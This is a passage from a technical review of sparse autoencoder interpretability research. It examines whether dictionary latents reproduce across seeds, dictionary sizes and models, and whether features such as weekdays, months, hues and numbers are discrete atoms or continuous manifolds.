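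In natural text, the days at first looked less clearly separated. In 32,799 web excerpts ending in a weekday, the activations for a single day scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 of the radius apart. If the scatter were round and bell-shaped, about a third of the activations would lie past the midpoint to a neighbouring day. Gupta and colleagues then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the seven days and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each. This reduced the scatter to 0.23, and on the same assumption fewer than 1% would cross a midpoint. Context therefore mostly moves all seven days together, without turning the ring.

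An SAE is not given these seven matched versions of a sentence, so its other latents have to account for the context. Any context they miss can still make the days harder to tell apart. But Gupta and colleagues could read the day almost perfectly from the activations at the weekday token, so the information that separates the days is available to a dictionary.

### What seven separate days mean for matching

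Latents on a continuous circle can rotate freely, but seven isolated days have one best arrangement of seven latents, with each latent pointing at its own day. An L1 penalty also favours seven latents, because an eighth would not lower the penalty and fewer than seven would need larger total activations to reconstruct every day exactly. TopK favours the same arrangement when few latents can be active at once, since this arrangement uses only one latent per weekday.

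The exact boundaries between such latents would hardly matter, because at least 31 degrees would separate two neighbouring days even if the shifts for early and late times moved each day 6.3 degrees towards the other. Two encoders could put their boundaries anywhere in this gap and their latents would still be active on the same inputs. The separation between the seven days therefore makes it more likely that different dictionaries learn seven latents that match in both direction and activation.

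This prediction fits the day-selective latents in Bhalla and colleagues' plots, but Gupta and colleagues did not test it because they trained no dictionaries. The prediction can also fail even if the days do not form a continuum. A dictionary with fewer than seven latents for the days has to combine some days arbitrarily, while one with 20 can split each day by context, for example with one Monday latent for news reports and another for opening hours. Context had a strong effect in the web excerpts, so many such splits are possible.

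The result also does not carry over easily to other concepts. A model may represent 99 ages as 99 separate points, but if a dictionary has only ten latents for them, most boundaries between latents fall between two neighbouring ages and could move by a year without making the dictionary much worse. Separate values determine the division only when there are about as many latents as values. Gupta and colleagues chose the weekdays because they are the standard example, and they acknowledge that a concept with seven values is especially likely to look discrete. They leave continuously varying concepts, such as colour, to later work.

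### A theory of atomic features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) extends the discrete view to all features. In this theory, a network builds every activation from a fixed set of atoms, each with its own direction, and apparent manifolds come from atoms that tend to be active together. Sufficiently good dictionaries should therefore recover the same latents, even for dates and colours.

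They start from the linear representation hypothesis in a strict form. The activation for an input $x$ is

$$f(x) = A\,z(x),$$

where the columns of $A$ are the atoms' directions, and the code $z(x)$ is non-negative with at most $K$ non-zero entries. They also require a constant $\gamma > 0$ such that

$$\|Av\| \ge \gamma\|v\|$$

for every vector $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries. It follows that two different codes never produce the same activation.

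If the atoms also occur in sufficiently varied combinations, the dictionary is, in a broad sense, unique up to the order of its latents. No other dictionary that reconstructs every activation exactly can use fewer active latents per input, and a smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many on some inputs.

Real dictionaries are too small to hold every atom, so the theory needs a second result, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle. Let $p_i$ be the fraction of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these fractions for all atoms except the $m$ most common. Under further conditions on the data, a nearly optimal dictionary with $m$ latents recovers every atom with

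$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ does not depend on the size of the dictionary. As dictionaries grow, they should keep the common atoms and add rarer ones. In a small dictionary, one latent may blend several atoms that often occur together, such as Saturday and Sunday. A larger dictionary should separate them and then stop, whereas tiling can go on dividing a continuous feature.

#### How well latents persist

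Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which convert each text into a single vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 latents had a match above 0.7 in every larger dictionary. When matches were measured by the correlation of activations instead, the share was 60% for Google's Gemini model and 66% for Nvidia's Nemotron.

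Tiling could also explain the result for directions. If a small dictionary covers a circle with eight latents and a larger one with 24, each of the eight has a partner within 7.5 degrees, with a cosine of at least 0.99. The activations are more informative, because a latent that covers 15 degrees in the middle of one that covers 45 has an activation similarity of only 0.59 with it. The largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the one with 4,096, so heavy subdivision should have eliminated most matches by activation. Most matches remained, which suggests that most latents in these dictionaries are not coarse tiles that a larger dictionary would divide. The other 34–40% could include tiles, blends of atoms or latents that did not reappear in training.

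Two other comparisons give less support for a universal set of atoms. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, which is far more than the principal components of the same data shared, but often less than half. The two embedding models' dictionaries, each with 131,072 latents, had about 11,000 matching pairs at a correlation threshold of 0.7, or 8% of each dictionary. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raised this to 27,000, or 21%.

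#### Where the theory leaves manifolds out

The assumptions exclude some continuous shapes. Suppose a circle is centred on the origin and two opposite points, $x$ and $-x$, both occur as activations, with codes $z$ and $z'$. Then $A(z+z') = 0$. Since $z + z'$ has at most $2K$ non-zero entries, the inequality above implies that it is zero. Because the codes are non-negative, both must then be zero, which contradicts $x$ being non-zero. The contradiction does not arise if all points on the circle also share a component in another direction. The cone in GPT-2, with its separate intensity direction, may be such a case.

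The recovery principle is more restrictive because it requires that whenever a group of $K$ atoms occurs together, their strengths vary over the full range of combinations, with a probability density that never falls below a fixed minimum. On a one-dimensional manifold, one number determines the strengths of all the latents involved, so their combinations form a curve and leave the rest of the range empty. The theorem therefore cannot show that the latents on a continuous loop are reproducible, and the case for treating loops as atoms has to come from experiments.

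### Twelve months and eight colours

Peng and colleagues ran two such experiments, both with the largest Gemini dictionary. They embedded the 366 calendar dates, written as a month and a day, and selected twelve latents related to months. They then applied PCA to the latents' activations, without using the decoder directions, and again found a loop. They argue that correlated activations are enough to produce a manifold even if the latents' directions have no special arrangement.

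The loop depends on how the latents overlap. If the twelve latents were active one at a time and equally strongly, all months would be equally far from one another, and PCA could not put them in order. Suppose instead that neighbouring months overlap by the same amount all year round, and let $s$ be each latent's variance and $c$ the covariance of neighbours, both measured relative to the covariance of more distant months. A pattern that goes around the year $\omega$ times then has the variance

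$$\lambda_\omega = s + 2c\cos\frac{2\pi\omega}{12}.$$

For positive $c$, this is largest at $\omega = 1$, so the first two principal components arrange the months in a circle. The arcs between months fill in only if the activations also change with the date, for example if the January latent weakens and the February latent strengthens towards the end of January.

Overlapping tiles behave in this way. The analysis shows that a small number of latents can produce a loop, which is consistent with both accounts. The accounts differ on whether another dictionary would contain the same twelve latents. Here it probably would, because every input includes the name of its month, so the boundaries between months are already marked in the text. Twelve latents that each covered the middle of one month to the middle of the next would group inputs with different month names.

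Colours are the better test because hue has no boundaries of this kind. Peng and colleagues embedded hexadecimal colour codes and kept 374 strongly saturated colours. Eight latents were enough to recover the arrangement of hues. The same latents responded to texts in several languages and to paintings, so they represent more than patterns in the codes. The boundaries between these latents may come from colour words. If "red" and "orange" appear in text far more often than references to the shades between them, these peaks could fix the position of a tiling even though hue is continuous.

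This evidence comes from a single dictionary, and Peng and colleagues chose both the latents and the range of colours by exploratory inspection. They give no matching scores for the eight colour latents or the twelve month latents, so it is unknown whether these belong to the majority that persists. In Llama, Bhalla and colleagues found latents with mixed selectivity across hue, which fits dilution better than a clean set of eight atoms. The models and inputs differ too much for the two results to contradict each other. A direct test would train several dictionaries on one network, with different sizes and seeds, and measure the range of hues that each latent covers. If colours consist of atoms, the number of hue latents should stop growing as dictionaries get larger, and their ranges should agree. Larger dictionaries should keep dividing the hues if they tile a continuum, with boundaries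 that agree only where colour words fix them.

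## Repeated dictionaries trained on one network

When the network is held fixed, any mismatch between latents comes from the dictionaries. The main experiments of this kind retrain a whole dictionary from new seeds and count how many of its latents reappear. They do not track a single manifold, such as hue, across dictionaries. The counts measure the mismatch, and their details give some indication of how much of it manifolds could cause.

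### How many latents return

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. All the SAEs were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the seed differed. Under the strict rule, a latent counts as shared only if its encoder and decoder weights both match it to the same latent in the other SAE. Two of these SAEs shared 42% of their latents by this rule. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%.

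These percentages are approximate. Latents whose encoder and decoder matchings agreed had an average cosine of 0.72 with their partners, just above the threshold of 0.7, so a slightly different threshold would change the count. An earlier write-up by EleutherAI, the group both researchers belong to, gave 53% instead of 42% for what appears to be the same comparison. But the mismatch does not depend on the threshold, since with 131,000 latents on Pythia, the encoder and decoder matchings disagreed for more than 30% of latents, regardless of their cosine.

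Paulo and Belrose then compared nine dictionaries. About 35% of the latents in any one of them had no match in the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of a match in each of the other dictionaries, only about 1% would have no match in any of them, so latents must differ greatly in how reproducible they are. The share of unmatched latents seemed to level off above zero as they added more dictionaries.

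Some unmatched latents have clear meanings. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicted when it would be active with 86.5% accuracy. The latent it was paired with in the other dictionary had an unrelated meaning, and their cosine similarity was only 0.10. Different tilings of a simple curve would not produce such a pair, since two tilings of eight latents on the loop with four equal harmonics have a decoder similarity of 0.50 even at the worst offset. The other dictionary more likely lacks this feature or spreads it over latents for other legal abbreviations.

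Paulo and Belrose mention that dictionaries trained with different seeds might break a nonlinear feature into directions in different ways, but they did not test this.

### Ninety-six dictionaries for GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues measured reproducibility latent by latent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 are active at a time. The SAEs saw the same billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. One dictionary served as the anchor. For each of its latents, with decoder direction $e_i^{(0)}$, the reappearance rate is the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contain a latent within the usual threshold:

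$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(e_i^{(0)}, e_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

The average rate was about 75%, well above the 42% for Pythia. But the rule is looser because it ignores the encoder, and the two results also differ in network, place in the network and dictionary size.

A latent counts as stable if it returns in at least 95% of the dictionaries and as unstable if it returns in at most 5%, which here means four or fewer. In one comparison, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable. In a second count for the same layer and dictionary size, they found 45% and 8%. Between 38% and 47% of latents therefore belong to neither group, although they describe the middle of the distribution as thinly populated. For the overall average to be 0.75, these latents must return in roughly 60–65% of dictionaries on average.

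Most of their analysis concerns the unstable latents, but the latents in between are better candidates for tiles of a manifold. Suppose each dictionary puts eight evenly spaced latents on the loop with four equal harmonics, at a random offset. Two latents pass the threshold if they are within 16.9 degrees of each other, and the nearest latent in another dictionary is at most 22.5 degrees away, so each latent has a match in about 75% of dictionaries. The average over the whole GPT-2 dictionary is the same, but this is a coincidence. Even if each dictionary had only one latent on the loop, at a random angle, it would have a match 9% of the time. Rotation on this loop therefore cannot make a latent unstable by the 5% standard, and on a plain circle with four or more evenly spaced latents it cannot cause any mismatch in direction.

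Rates near zero require dictionaries to be free to vary in many more dimensions. If two dictionaries cover the same subspace with two opposite latents on each axis, but orient their axes randomly, a latent from one reappears in the other 29% of the time in eight dimensions. The rate falls to 5% at about 14 dimensions and 3% at 16. A curved manifold could span this many dimensions, but the circles, lines and bowls found in language models so far seem to need far fewer.

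A rotating tiling would also produce a pattern that average rates don't show. In the example above, all eight latents match in some dictionaries and none match in others. Groups of latents that match or fail to match together would be good evidence of a shared loop. Ninety-six dictionaries should be enough to look for such groups, but Gerasimov and colleagues report only the separate rates.

### Dictionary size and training time

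Larger dictionaries were usually less reproducible in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, but Gerasimov and colleagues found no uniform trend. The table gives the shares of unstable and stable latents in some of their TopK dictionaries.

| Network and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 22% unstable, 34% stable | 16%, 36% | 9%, 39% |
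| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3%, 48% | 4%, 47% | 4%, 43% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6%, 51% | 10%, 57% | 47%, 32% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5%, 68% | 0.8%, 63% | 2%, 51% |

If tiling were the only factor, larger dictionaries would match better by direction. With 16 latents instead of eight on the loop with four harmonics, every latent has a partner with a cosine of at least 0.86, whatever the offset. Finer tiling of simple manifolds is therefore unlikely to be the cause where reproducibility falls with size. Larger dictionaries also have room for rarer features, and with the same number of training tokens, each latent is active on fewer of them.

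Paulo and Belrose explain that a larger dictionary may replace one latent of a smaller dictionary with several more specific latents. Leask and colleagues found both new and duplicate latents in their larger GPT-2 dictionary. They also trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an existing dictionary and found that it could break latents down further. Dictionaries of different sizes can therefore match only partly because the larger one splits a category such as "animals" into "dogs" and "cats", even when no continuous feature is involved.

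When Gerasimov and colleagues varied the number of training tokens from 10 million to 10 billion, the unstable share fell early on, was 10% at one billion tokens, and flattened at about 8%. A shortage of training tokens therefore explains little of the remaining instability. The dictionaries may still be stuck in different local optima, which more data of the same kind would not change.

The choice of seed can also affect comparisons between dictionaries trained on different layers. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the Gemma Scope dictionaries started from the same seed, so matches across layers may look better than they would with independent seeds.

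### Sparsity rules

The rule for switching latents on matters a lot. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of $k$ at once.

| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
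| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

With TopK, allowing more active latents improves reconstruction but makes the latents less reproducible, as Paulo and Belrose also found. Designs that reconstruct equally well can still differ in reproducibility. JumpReLU with 93 active latents explains as much variance as TopK with 80, but has only a third as many unstable latents.

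The L1 dictionaries are by far the most reproducible. Paulo and Belrose saw the same advantage on GPT-2, and they cite Leask and colleagues among earlier groups that found more than 90% of latents shared between seeds in smaller ReLU dictionaries. The advantage fits the theory of tiling in one respect, because an L1 penalty favours evenly spaced latents while TopK leaves their spacing largely unconstrained. But Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK's discontinuous activation function may also produce more local optima, whether or not there are manifolds.

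The low figure for L1 also does not rule out circles in GPT-2 that can be divided at any point. If two dictionaries divide a plain circle at different points, their latents still match in direction. Comparing the latents' activations could reveal the difference, but neither group matched latents between seeds that way.

### What the unstable latents respond to

The unstable latents are much less important than the stable ones and are active less often, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. That is still about 1.8 million activations in a billion training tokens, so the average unstable latent has plenty of examples, although a few frequent latents may raise that average.

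To test how much stable and unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set randomly chosen latents of each kind to zero after encoding. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than makes up for the difference in frequency. Removing stable latents still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions far more. Redundancy among overlapping tiles does not explain why removing unstable latents had so little effect, because the remaining latents' activations were fixed and could not compensate. The unstable directions still have some use. When the researchers built a dictionary from the latents that returned most often and trained it briefly, some latents drifted towards less reproducible directions.

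Many unstable latents respond to the spelling of words. In automatically generated explanations, the word "substring" appeared for 38.9% of unstable latents but only 11.3% of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared for 4.1% of unstable latents and 32.0% of stable ones. These figures cover only latents whose explanations predicted their activity reasonably well. Typical unstable latents respond to words that begin with "Tor", "Tro" or "wr", while typical stable ones respond to reflexive pronouns or to phrases such as "no longer". GPT-5 distinguished the two groups with 88% accuracy from the explanations alone.

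This suggests another kind of arbitrary division, one that needs no manifold, rather than the division of a continuous feature such as years, colours or curves. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, many of them fragments of words, and a dictionary of 16,384 latents has to combine some of them. One unstable latent responds to words starting with "Rum", "mist" and "of", which looks like such a combination. This explanation would also fit the sharp fall in unstable latents at layer 4 of GPT-2 as the dictionary grows, since a larger dictionary has to combine fewer fragments, but it does not fit the rise at layer 7 of Pythia.

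A control experiment also fits this explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Far fewer latents were stable and most were unstable, although their automatic explanations could still score well. A random network preserves differences between tokens but has learned no categories that could guide how a dictionary groups them.

Rarity can produce instability even when every feature is a fixed direction. In Peng and colleagues' theory of atomic features, a dictionary of limited size is only certain to recover the more common atoms. A rare feature also contributes little to the loss, so several ways of representing it cost nearly the same. Gerasimov and colleagues tested a related idea by changing how the loss weighs errors. If $r$ is the reconstruction error and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the activations, they trained on

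$$r^{\top}(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-\alpha}\,r,$$

where $\alpha = 0$ gives the usual squared error and larger values count errors in low-variance directions more heavily. Raising $\alpha$ could reduce the unstable share, at a large cost in explained variance. This points to weak pressure from the ordinary loss rather than an exact symmetry. On a uniform circle, where both directions have the same variance, the new weighting would only rescale the error, and every rotation would remain equally good.

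Frequently active latents without matches in other dictionaries may be more relevant to manifolds than rare ones. Paulo and Belrose found many unmatched latents that were active more often than latents with a match in every dictionary. In Michaud and colleagues' allocation model, common manifolds receive the most latents, so some of these unmatched latents could be tiles of a manifold. But EleutherAI saw them as evidence of absorption. In absorption, a latent for words that start with L does not activate on "lion" because "lion" has its own latent, and these exceptions may differ between seeds. The later paper reports no evidence of absorption in these SAEs, but the available test was not designed for MLP outputs.

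### The subspace that unstable latents share

The strongest evidence for common structure behind the unstable latents comes from their directions taken together. Gerasimov and colleagues put the decoder directions of a group of latents into a matrix and computed its singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, which measure how far the directions spread along each of a set of perpendicular axes. The effective rank is

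$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k q_k \log q_k\Big), \qquad q_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

If the directions spread equally along $r$ axes and not at all along the others, the effective rank is $r$. Evenly spaced latents on a plain circle have an effective rank of two.

For unstable latents, the effective rank was 0.59 to 0.65 of the full 768 dimensions, depending on how strictly the researchers defined "unstable". For stable latents, it was 0.80 to 0.81. They compared groups of equal size, so the difference does not simply reflect the larger number of stable latents.

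The region also carries over from one dictionary to another. They took the $r$ most important axes of the unstable latents in dictionary $a$ and measured how much of the spread of the unstable latents in dictionary $s$ lies within them:

$$\mathrm{EV}^{(a\to s)}(r) = \frac{\|P^{(a)}(r)\,X^{(s)}\|_F^2}{\|X^{(s)}\|_F^2}.$$

Here $X^{(s)}$ holds the unstable decoder directions of dictionary $s$, and $P^{(a)}(r)$ projects them onto the axes from dictionary $a$. The axes from another dictionary did almost as well as the dictionary's own. A linear classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their direction also worked almost as well on other dictionaries. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.7, whereas labelling every latent as unstable would score about 0.2.

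The unstable latents therefore do not point in random directions, but the "lower-rank" region still has about 450 to 500 effective dimensions. A random subspace of 450 dimensions would contain 59% of the spread of any set of directions on average, so 59% is the baseline for comparison. A region this large could contain a hundred small loops or none. If the unstable latents in every dictionary respond mainly to word fragments, they should share a region because the network represents word fragments there. A shared curve would be stronger evidence of a shared continuous feature, but finding one would require looking at where activations lie inside the region, which the decoder directions alone do not show.

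Gerasimov and colleagues support their reading with a synthetic model. It has 100 fixed directions in a 32-dimensional space, and 20 of those directions lie in one plane. Each activation is the sum of eight randomly chosen directions of equal strength. TopK SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 directions almost perfectly, but the latents for the plane reappeared across seeds only about 25% of the time.

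Rotation within the plane cannot by itself explain a rate as low as 25%. If latents with non-negative activations cover a plane, at least half of all directions in it are within the threshold of one of them. The low rate suggests that many of the learned latents point partly out of the plane and mix it with other features, or that they leave some of the plane uncovered. This fits the subspace similarity the researchers measured between seeds, which is above chance but does not show that the planes are identical.

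The model also differs from a continuous manifold in having true directions to find. The researchers recovered some of them from the reconstruction errors. They selected activations $h$ with exactly one active unstable latent, took the reconstruction $\hat h$, and computed

$$h - \hat h + \hat g,$$

where $\hat g$ is the contribution of the unstable latent. If the stable latents are correct, this removes everything except the true direction from the plane. The resulting vectors gather around the original directions, and a clustering algorithm that knew how many there were could partly recover them. On a continuous circle, the same vectors would fill arcs instead of forming clusters. Applied to GPT-2, a version of this method might help to separate arbitrary tiles from badly recovered directions, although real networks do not reveal how many clusters to look for.

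Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show that this mechanism causes every unstable latent. The experiment shows that a crowded subspace can cause instability, but the features in it need not be continuous.

### A network whose activations form a surface

Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, retrained dictionaries on the continuous activations of small networks that solve differential equations, such as the heat equation. Each network takes a position and a time and returns the value of the solution there. The 128 activations in its last hidden layer vary smoothly with these two inputs, so they form a surface with at most two intrinsic dimensions.

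Three SAEs with 512 latents and an L1 penalty were trained on each of 18 networks. After one-to-one matching, the average decoder similarity between seeds was 0.353, and only 1.5% of latents had a similarity above 0.7. For comparison, a given direction in 128 dimensions has a cosine similarity of about 0.27 with the nearest of 512 random directions. These L1 dictionaries were thus almost unrelated, whereas 81% of the latents in one L1 dictionary for GPT-2 were stable.

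A clean tiling of the continuous surface should have given the opposite result. With 512 latents on a two-dimensional surface, neighbouring tiles would be close together, so most latents should have a near match in direction unless the surface bends through very many dimensions. The codes were also dense, with 77 to 141 latents (15–28% of the dictionary) active at a time, which is closer to dilution than to tiling.

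Patil and colleagues also trained only briefly, making 600 passes over 16,000 points in batches of 8,192, or about 1,200 updates. They attribute the mismatch to the general non-uniqueness of sparse codes and do not claim that it comes from tiling. Their result shows that an L1 penalty does not guarantee reproducible latents, but because the codes were dense and training was short, the role of the surface is unclear.

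### Different designs on the same manifold

Bhalla and colleagues come closest to comparing dictionaries on a known manifold in a language model, though their Llama SAEs differ in design and not only in seed. They used optimal transport to compare the SAEs' decoder directions, activations on random text, and activations on inputs from one manifold at a time.

The decoder directions agreed only weakly. Agreement was worst for designs such as SpaDE, which represent an activation by its position among landmark points instead of as a sum of directions. SpaDE also reconstructs the activations less accurately, which may explain part of its disagreement. Latent activations on random text agreed slightly more than the decoder directions, but showed no clear alignment. On inputs from a single manifold, the dictionaries agreed strongly. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that changing the design changes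 the individual latents but preserves the geometry they encode together.

We would expect this result if each dictionary divided the same shape differently, as in the paper's account of equivalent tilings. However, the paper also notes that an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry. Two accurate dictionaries will therefore agree on the overall shape of the years or the weekdays almost regardless of how their latents represent it.

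The manifold inputs are also much narrower than random text, which involves thousands of features. They mostly repeat one sentence with a different temperature, age or date. Dictionaries might agree better on any set of sentences this uniform, even if the sentences differed only in unrelated names. Comparing dictionaries on sentences like that would show how much of the agreement depends on the continuous shape. Without that comparison, the strong agreement could reflect different tilings of one curve, or just dictionaries that reconstruct the same narrow set of sentences well.

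## Dictionaries compared across separately trained models

Two networks can have a low matching score because they represent the feature with different shapes or because their dictionaries divide the same shape differently. To tell which, one has to compare the shapes before the latents.

### Why text should give different models the same circle

Engels and colleagues found the months arranged in a circle in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace such circles to the text that models learn from. Their theory concerns word embeddings, simple language models that learn one fixed vector per word from how often words appear near each other. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear in the same short window, and $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$, the relevant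 quantity is

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}.$$

The entry $M_{ij}$ is positive when words $i$ and $j$ occur together more often than chance. If $M$ has no negative eigenvalues and the word vectors have enough dimensions, training makes the inner product of the vectors for $i$ and $j$ equal to $M_{ij}$.

The central assumption is translation symmetry, which means that $M_{ij}$ depends only on the distance between the two words along the feature. April and June then occur together as often, relative to chance, as October and December. Write $C(d)$ for the value at a distance of $d$ months, and take a wave that goes around the year $k$ times, so that $\omega = 2\pi k/12$. Since $C(d) = C(-d)$, the sine terms cancel and

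$$\sum_d C(d)\cos\big(\omega(i+d)\big) = \cos(\omega i)\sum_d C(d)\cos(\omega d).$$

Multiplying the wave by $M$ returns the same wave, scaled by a number $\lambda_k$. The principal components of the month vectors are therefore waves, and up to a constant the vector for month $i$ is

$$\Big(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\cos\tfrac{2\pi i}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_1}\sin\tfrac{2\pi i}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\cos\tfrac{4\pi i}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\sin\tfrac{4\pi i}{12},\ \dots\Big).$$

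The first two coordinates trace a circle, and the later ones are harmonics like those of the curve loop in InceptionV1. In Wikipedia, $M_{ij}$ falls off roughly exponentially with the interval between two months. For a finely spaced cycle, this gives $\lambda_k \propto 1/(1+\pi^2\sigma^2k^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the range of the fall-off. The slowest waves are therefore the largest. For twelve months, the same formula puts at most 63% of the variance in the circle and the rest in the higher harmonics. Years do not wrap around, so the theory gives an open curve made of waves with non-integer frequencies, which looks rippled in three dimensions.

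The derivation does not depend on the details of a particular network. If two models learn from text with the same co-occurrence statistics, the inner products between their month vectors agree, so the two sets of vectors can differ only by a rotation or reflection. Even for word embeddings, this result requires an extra assumption. The usual algorithms learn two vectors per word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context. The statistics then determine the shape only up to an invertible linear map, so a circle in one model could be an ellipse in another. Karkada and colleagues remove this freedom by assuming a special starting point for training.

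The two models' training texts need not agree in every detail. When Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia statistics, the months still formed a circle in the right order. They get this order from the many other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach". Ten seasonal words were enough to restore it, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

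#### How well the prediction fits

Karkada and colleagues estimated $\sigma$ from Wikipedia and compared the predicted curves with word vectors trained on Wikipedia and with activations in Gemma 2 2B. As predicted, the months formed a loop and the years formed an open curve. The largest components for the 48 contiguous US states varied slowly across the map, as predicted, in the word vectors, Gemma 2 2B and Google's text embedding model EmbeddingGemma. The predicted frequencies and relative sizes of the waves were roughly right, but the predicted absolute sizes usually were not, because the real $M$ has many negative eigenvalues.

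The other deviations have identifiable causes. "May" lies off the circle of word vectors because it is also a verb, and Karkada and colleagues left it out when computing the principal components. In Gemma, adding the words "The month of the year is" before the month's name made the distortion fade over the layers. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, about which Wikipedia has many articles. Gemma also splits years into single digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations.

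This is good evidence that text statistics can produce the shapes, but weaker evidence that language models in general share them. Both large models tested come from Google's Gemma family, and the proofs cover only word embeddings. The theory also assigns one vector to each word, so it places twelve months on a loop without filling the arcs between them. Treating each calendar date as a single word gave 365 points on the same kind of loop, which is closer to a continuum.

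In this theory, translation symmetry also lets a dictionary's tiling slide along a loop without changing the loss, so two models can learn the same loop from the same statistics while their dictionaries divide it at different points. Departures from symmetry might make the divisions line up. For example, if two models learn from much the same histories, tile boundaries in both could settle at the kinks at the world wars.

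The harmonics also lower the matching score here, as they do on the curve loop. Suppose a cycle is finely spaced and its co-occurrences fall off slowly. If two dictionaries each covered it with eight latents, and one dictionary's tiles were shifted by half a tile from the other's, their decoder similarity would be about 0.65, even if the two models' loops were identical and perfectly aligned.

### When similar spectra hide different representations

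Comparing shapes can easily mislead, and number tokens are an example. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies the vectors that models assign to the tokens for 0 to 999. It treats the sequence of vectors as a signal and computes its Fourier spectrum, which measures how much of the signal repeats with each period. Spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10 appear in Transformers such as Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, in Mamba and other non-Transformer models, and in older word embeddings. They even appear in the frequencies of the numbers in text, with no model involved.

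A spike at period 10 suggests that a model groups numbers by their last digit. To test this, Fu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the numbers' vectors to predict each number's remainder after division by 10. They report Cohen's $\kappa$, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect classification. They trained each model, with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens, except where they altered the text.

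| Model and training text | Readout of the last digit ($\kappa$) |
| --- | --- |
| Transformer | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a modern recurrent network | 78 |
| word2vec, a word embedding | 29 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | Chance |
| Transformer, at most one number per sequence | 45 |
| Transformer, numbers exchanged between texts | 29 |
| Transformer, each number redrawn by its frequency | Chance |

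All of these models had the spikes, and the LSTM's spike at period 10 was larger than the Transformer's. The spectrum measures only averages. If we group the numbers by last digit and average the vectors in each group, the total power at period 10 and its harmonics is $N$ times the variance of these ten averages, where $N$ is the number of tokens. This power does not depend on how widely the vectors scatter around their group's average. In the LSTM, the groups overlap because the vectors scatter so widely along the directions that separate the averages. Fu and colleagues prove that the power can be arbitrarily large while no linear classifier does noticeably better than chance.

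This scatter affects what a dictionary learns, because dictionaries are trained on individual activations. The Llama dictionaries that Bhalla and colleagues studied contained latents for the last digit of a year. A dictionary for the LSTM's number vectors would probably not contain such clean last-digit latents. That mismatch would reflect a real difference between the models, despite their similar spectra.

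Even networks that differ only in their seed can represent numbers differently. Fu and colleagues trained Transformers only on addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits and took several tokens, the models developed the same periodic structure under both optimizers. When the numbers were below 1,000 and took one token each, the spectra varied with the optimizer and the seed, and the last digit stayed nearly unreadable. Fu and colleagues explain that longer sums force the model to compute each three-digit token as a remainder modulo 1,000, while single-token sums do not.

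### Shared geometry among ordinary words

In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) compared 23 language models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They put about 300 words into the same short prompts and used CKA to test whether the same pairs of words were similar in different models. They also compared how the activations for each of 40 words varied over 100 Wikipedia passages. For most pairs of models, CKA between layers at the same fraction of each model's depth stayed above 0.7 on both comparisons, with a modest drop near the final layers.

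The effects of changing context were also partly shared across models. A word's activation moved when the prompt asked about the word's sensory properties instead of just naming it. Hu and colleagues predicted these movements in Llama, Ministral and Gemma models from the similarities between the movements in Qwen2.5-7B. The predictions were far better than those from shuffled similarities, which were almost useless.

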